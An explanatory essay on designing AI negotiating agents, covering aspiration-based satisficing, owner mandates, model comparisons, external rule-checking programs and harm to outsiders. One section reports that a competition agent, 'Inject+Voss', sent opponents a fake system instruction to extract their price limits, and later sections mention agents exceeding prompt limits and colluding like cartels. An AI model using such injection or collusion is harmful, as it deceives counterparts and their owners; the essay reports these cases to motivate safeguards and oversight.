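An agent that takes a payoff of 10 in 3/8 of cases and a payoff of 2 in the other 5/8 has an average payoff of 3/8 × 10 + 5/8 × 2 = 5. A maximiser would take the 10 every time, and so would a satisficer with an aspiration level of 5.

If the task takes several steps, the agent also has to carry its target forward. The version with a single target works as follows.

1. Working back from the end, the agent calculates the lowest and highest total it could expect from each situation and after each action. A target is feasible if it lies between the two.
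2. For each action, the agent finds the feasible total closest to its current target. This becomes the action's own target.
3. It picks one action whose own target is no higher than the current target and one whose own target is no lower, and mixes them so that the average is right.
4. When it sees what has happened, it sets a new target at the same relative position between the new lowest and highest totals.

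Suppose the agent has a target of 50 and approaches a partner that is equally likely to be eager or reluctant. Depending on how it bargains, it can expect between 40 and 100 from an eager partner and between 0 and 40 from a reluctant one. Before it knows which partner it faces, its expected result can therefore range from 20 to 70, and 50 is three fifths of the way up that range. Once it knows, it sets its new target three fifths of the way up the range for that partner, which is 76 for an eager partner and 24 for a reluctant one. These average 50. If it had kept aiming for 50, it would have got 50 from the eager partner and at most 40 from the reluctant one, an average of at most 45.

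An agent could also meet a target on average by making one random choice whether to maximise or minimise from then on. SatisfIA aims to avoid such extremes. Keeping each action's target close to the current one usually leaves moderate actions available, and the agent can choose among them by other criteria, such as avoiding side effects.

### What the theorem covers

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an owner can ask for ten apples or oranges in total at no more than €1 each. As in Selten's theory, an owner can set goals for price and delivery without saying how much a day's delay is worth.

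The agent's expected totals will provably fall within the range the owner has set if the goal is feasible, the agent knows the probabilities of what follows each action, and the task never returns to an earlier state. The amount of computation rises in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states. One preparatory step has no proven limit on computation, though in simulations the amount it needed grew slowly with the number of quantities being totaled.

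The guarantee covers only the agent's average result. In the example with actions worth 2 and 10, the agent gets 2 in five cases out of eight. If its fallback is worth 3, it would have done better without a deal in those cases. Dima and colleagues' method can also cap the probability of a bad event, such as getting 2. But with a cap of 1 percent, the agent would have to choose the 10 at least 99 percent of the time and could no longer average 5. A target therefore suits an agent that makes many small purchases better than one that negotiates a single large contract. Partners of an agent with a target can predict only its average, not its next move.

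### Attempts to learn a target

Heitzig's work on these agents began with learning by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a bachelor's internship project that Heitzig supervised, adapted Q-learning to pursue targets. The results were promising in simple repeated choices but poor in more complex tasks.

One reason is that a maximiser has to learn only which action is best, while an agent with a target has to learn how much each action is worth. Suppose two actions are worth 2 and 10, but an agent estimates them at 1 and 5. A maximiser still picks the right action. An agent with a target of 5 also picks the second action every time, and gets 10 instead of 5. In the experiments, early estimates were similarly too low, so the agents began by maximising and overshot their targets. Later in training they compensated by avoiding rewards towards the end of each run.

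Heitzig then switched to agents that plan with a given model of the world, which led to the 2024 theorem. Dima and colleagues report that preliminary experiments suggest learning is viable for a single quantity. SatisfIA relies on about 15 part-time volunteers and runs its simulations in simple test environments such as gridworlds, where an agent moves around a small grid. Nobody appears to have tried the design in bargaining. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that most of the methods it groups with satisficers and quantilizers have not been tested in frontier systems.

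Bargaining would be a hard test for an aspiration-based agent. Like a maximiser, it would need to estimate how likely the other side is to accept each offer, and these estimates would have to be accurate, not just good enough to rank its options. The other side could also change its behaviour once it noticed that the agent sometimes settles for little.

### What to put in the mandate

The owner of a language-model agent usually states the goal in a written mandate, and the prices in it seem to matter more than the tone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone.

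Some employees asked for aggressive bargaining. Their items sold for about $6 more, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the aggressive instructions had no significant effect on selling prices. They also did not significantly change the chance of a sale or what buyers paid.

An agent can also keep its opening target when it should change it, since Shah and colleagues found that models returned to fixed points regardless of their bargaining power. The owner can also set the agent's patience, and Liang and Xu found that misstating it is sometimes advantageous.

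*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition led by MIT researchers, which found that an agent's manner does matter. People wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all of which ran on GPT-4o-mini, a model now at least two major versions behind. Every agent faced every other in negotiations over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), which announced the study's publication in *PNAS*, gives the total as over 180,000 negotiations.

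GPT-4.5 rated the warmth of each prompt from 0 to 100. Warmer agents reached deals more often, and in the rental and job negotiations they earned more points overall. But when negotiations ended in a deal, warmer agents claimed less and more dominant agents claimed more.

Whether an agent should bargain warmly or coldly depends on what its owner gets if the talks fail. Suppose a warm agent makes a deal 90 percent of the time and gets 50 from each deal, while a cold agent makes a deal 70 percent of the time and gets 60. If the owner gets nothing when talks fail, the warm agent averages 45 and the cold one 42. If the owner gets 30 when talks fail, the warm agent averages 48 and the cold one 51.

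An agent can also be both warm and tough. One called "Therapist 2.0" had instructions to build rapport above all else, but also to use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It reached deals and claimed value effectively. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", had a prompt that called for ruthless tactics, and it struggled because other agents kept walking away.

These results are only correlations, because participants decided how warm to make their prompts, and those who chose warmth may have written better prompts in other ways. The competition covered only one-off negotiations between two agents. In a coalition game, an agent that walks away from a ruthless one may still find another partner, so ruthlessness could hurt an agent more there.

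### Keeping the floor secret

One of the most successful agents at claiming value, "Inject+Voss", got opponents to reveal their limits by sending them what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from their opening offer to their best and final one. It assured them that it would not see the answers. Opponents rated it among the worst agents to deal with, but they had already revealed their figures.

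It is safer to leave the floor out of the prompt, because a model can't reveal a figure it doesn't have. The prompt can contain an opening target and an aspiration level, while a separate program holds the floor and refuses anything below it. The disadvantage is that the model may turn down a deal between its aspiration level and the floor. The owner could reduce this risk by telling the model to lower its aspiration level as the deadline approaches, although an opponent that learned the schedule could exploit it.

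The competition's overall winner, "NegoMate", set walk-away thresholds. Its prompt included instructions to reason about its role, its objectives and the importance of each issue before every negotiation. Vaccaro and colleagues report that the agent with the most points in the rental and job negotiations prepared similarly and had instructions to hide its reasoning from opponents.

### Which model should bargain

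Project Deal also included a comparison that the participants didn't know about. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Both models are now one major version behind.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals on average than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are large relative to the average price of about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

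The people with the weaker model mostly didn't seem to notice the price gap. They and the other participants rated the fairness of their deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the average was 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a difference that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to show that nobody noticed.

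Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap in retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 percent more. Retail goods have familiar prices, so a stronger agent may have less room to gain than it would when trading second-hand belongings.

Owners can judge an agent by replaying the same negotiation with a different model and comparing the prices, as Anthropic did, but not by whether its deals seem fair. Opponents who know which model an agent runs on can likewise practise against a copy of it.

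### Who proposes and how votes count

A random draw gives every agent the same chance of proposing, but any single deal still favors the proposer in Baron and Ferejohn's model. Agents that meet repeatedly can take turns proposing. Each agent can instead state a demand, and who moves first doesn't matter at the separating demands of 50 each.

With language-model agents, the quality of the proposals matters too. Ali's proposers often proposed plans that failed, even though another party had already named one that would have benefited everyone. A simple remedy is to put each party's preferred plan to a vote before the negotiation ends.

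In Ali's tests, majority voting imposed losses on some groups, and unanimity blocked most deals. A compromise is to let a majority decide but require it to compensate anyone who would lose. In one of Ali's games, the proposer's favourite plan gave the three groups payoffs of 77, 33 and 71, and the second group vetoed it because its fallback was 42. If the proposer had transferred 10 to that group, the payoffs would have been 67, 43 and 71, and all three groups would have done better than their fallbacks. The total of 181 is also higher than the 169 and 154 from the two plans that benefited everyone without compensation. But compensation works only if the groups can transfer payoffs, and it gives each group a reason to exaggerate its losses.

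### What information to show

A proposer that sees everyone's payoffs and fallbacks can find every acceptable deal, but it can also work out the least it has to offer each partner. Counts of how many groups would gain reveal much less, and they helped Ali's proposers. A neutral program could hold the payoffs and show proposers only the counts, if the agents report their payoffs honestly.

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) tested whether LLM agents bid honestly in an auction designed to encourage honesty. Three agents made sealed bids for an item worth 40, 65 and 90 to them. The highest bidder won but paid only the second-highest bid, so no agent could gain by bidding anything other than its true value. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was 90 in all 30 auctions. Llama 3.1 8B's winning bid was 90 only once and otherwise ranged from 75 to 100.

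The right agent won every time, so an overseer who checked only the results would have seen no difference between the models. But an agent that bid 75 for an item worth 90 would have lost it if the nearest rival had bid 80. Some models don't bid honestly even under a rule that makes honesty the best policy, so owners need to check for this again when they change models.

### When no division is stable

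When the core is empty, as in the unequal game, learning agents may cycle forever, so the rules have to end the negotiation.

The simplest rule is to make the first accepted deal final. This is quick but favours whoever proposes first. A fixed deadline allows counter-offers but gives agents a reason to hold back until the last moment. A random ending makes holding back risky, but some negotiations will end without a deal. If neither side has a fallback and the talks have a 10 percent chance of collapsing after each round, waiting another round reduces the expected value of a given deal by 10 percent, just as a discount factor of 0.9 would.

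Another option is to let agents leave a deal for a better one but charge each of them a fee, f. In the unequal game, agents 2 and 3 will stay in the whole group if their shares add up to at least 100 − 2f, because they could earn 100 as a pair but would both have to pay. The limits for the other pairs are 80 − 2f and 60 − 2f. Adding the three conditions, as in the test for an empty core, gives

200 ≥ 240 − 6f,

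so the fee must be at least 6.67. At that level the only stable division is about (13, 33, 53), which gives each agent 6.67 less than it demands in the separating vector (20, 40, 60).

In the majority game, an exit fee of about 17 is enough to stabilise an equal three-way split. A split of 50, 50 and 0 would need a fee of 50, because the excluded agent would give up almost everything to get in. Moderate exit fees therefore favour deals that include everyone. But they also hold agents to deals that turn out badly, and someone has to collect the fees.

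### Checks outside the model

A model may ignore a limit that is set only in its prompt. Stanford HAI describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. Some of the older models in Liang and Xu's experiment also signed loss-making contracts despite instructions to reject them. An ordinary program can prevent this by blocking any deal that breaks the limit.

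Albayaydh and Zhao designed such a program for Agent2Agent, a standard Google launched in 2025 for communication between agents from different organisations. The standard covers how agents exchange messages but not whether their bargaining makes sense. The program sits between the agents and checks each message against rules such as these.

- Offers must come in the right order.
- The shares that the two sides claim of any item can't add up to more than the whole.
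- Nobody can change the deadline.
- An agent can't make an offer that is worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason.

The program sends back messages that break a firm rule and passes on suspicious ones with a warning. Taken literally, the last rule would require any agent that concedes steadily to give a reason, and most programmed negotiators concede steadily.

In the main test, two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. Agent 1 valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and agent 2 had the opposite values. The best division gives all of A to agent 1 and all of B to agent 2, for a total of 400. Splitting both goods equally gives 300, or 75 percent of the best. Each condition had 30 negotiations.

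| Model | Condition | Reached a deal | Average share of best total | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free conversation | about 97% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed message format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free conversation | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed message format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
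| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

The averages and standard deviations cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. The checks made results more consistent but not much better. The gain in consistency is clear only for Llama 3.1 8B, because the other model's standard deviation fell only from 6.6 to 5.8, which could easily be chance with so few negotiations. Both models are small and well behind current ones, and neither achieved most of the gain from trading one good for the other.

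Albayaydh and Zhao's message rules also omit the most useful check, that nobody ends up worse off than without a deal, even though the paper defines this condition, called individual rationality, as one of its goals. A shared program could test for it only if it knew everyone's fallback. Each owner can instead run a private check that lets their agent sign a contract only if it is worth at least as much as the owner's fallback.

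In Sarker and colleagues' games, private checks would have stopped every deal that left a party below its fallback, though some groups might then have reached no deal.

A private check that blocks deals below an agent's floor is easy to write for a price but much harder for a long contract with penalties and conditions. It prevents losses but not poor deals, so an agent with a fallback of 20 could still sign for 21 when 55 was available. An opponent might discover the floor by proposing slightly different prices until one passes, which is a reason to limit how many contracts an agent can submit. The check also can't detect manipulation in ordinary language if the figures stay within the rules.

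The framework has not yet worked for groups. In another of Albayaydh and Zhao's tests, three agents had six rounds to agree on how to divide five tasks among themselves, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao suspect that the message format was too strict and the task too hard for the model.

### How much to reveal

Owners have good reason to announce that a private check exists, because partners can then believe an agent that refuses a low offer. Proving the exact floor is riskier, since it rewards owners for setting the floor too high. Suppose two agents can earn 100 together and have fallbacks of 20 and 10. If both owners install a floor of 60, the agents can't make a deal, even though one would leave them 70 better off in total.

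An overseer needs more information than a partner does. To tell whether an agent followed its mandate, the overseer has to see the true floor, the instructions and the full record of offers, including those that the agent or its check refused. The owner can give the overseer this access without showing anything to opponents.

### Harm to people outside the deal

These checks protect only the parties to the negotiation. The characteristic function includes only what a coalition's members earn, so a deal can be in the core, win every vote and beat every fallback while harming people outside it. Suppose two sellers can earn an extra 100 by agreeing to raise prices, which costs their customers 130. Agents that are good at cooperating will find this deal sooner. If cooperation meant keeping prices high, the learners that came to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would be forming a cartel.

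When a coalition in the majority game merely leaves an agent out, that agent gets zero, as it would if nobody made a deal. The coalition harms the agent only if it also makes the agent's fallback worse, for instance by buying up the supplies the agent needs to work alone.

One remedy is to make the coalition pay for the harm it causes. The sellers' agreement would then be worth −30 instead of 100, and agents that refuse anything below their fallback would reject it. But someone would have to measure the harm, and the sellers have no reason to help.

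Giving outsiders a veto avoids the measurement but blocks too much. A firm that wins a contract by offering a lower price harms its rivals, but customers would lose if those rivals could stop it. The rules can instead ban particular agreements, such as fixing prices or taking turns to win auctions. A program can search messages for such agreements, but agents may reach the same understanding by exchanging favours, which no single message would reveal. Agents exchanged favours like this in Kumar and colleagues' experiment.

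A target-based agent could also have an acceptable range for its effect on outsiders. For example, its owner could ask for an average gain of 20 to 30 with an average loss to outsiders of at most 5. Unlike a maximiser, the agent would have no reason to cause all the harm allowed once its own gain was in range. Dima and colleagues also suggest having agents prefer acceptable actions with fewer side effects. Setting a range for harm still requires a way to measure it, and limits only the average.

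Predictability can help a cartel, because each seller can tell how the others will respond if it cuts its price. It can also help a competition authority, which could test the same agents in a simulated market to see whether they charge more against one another than against sellers that always compete.
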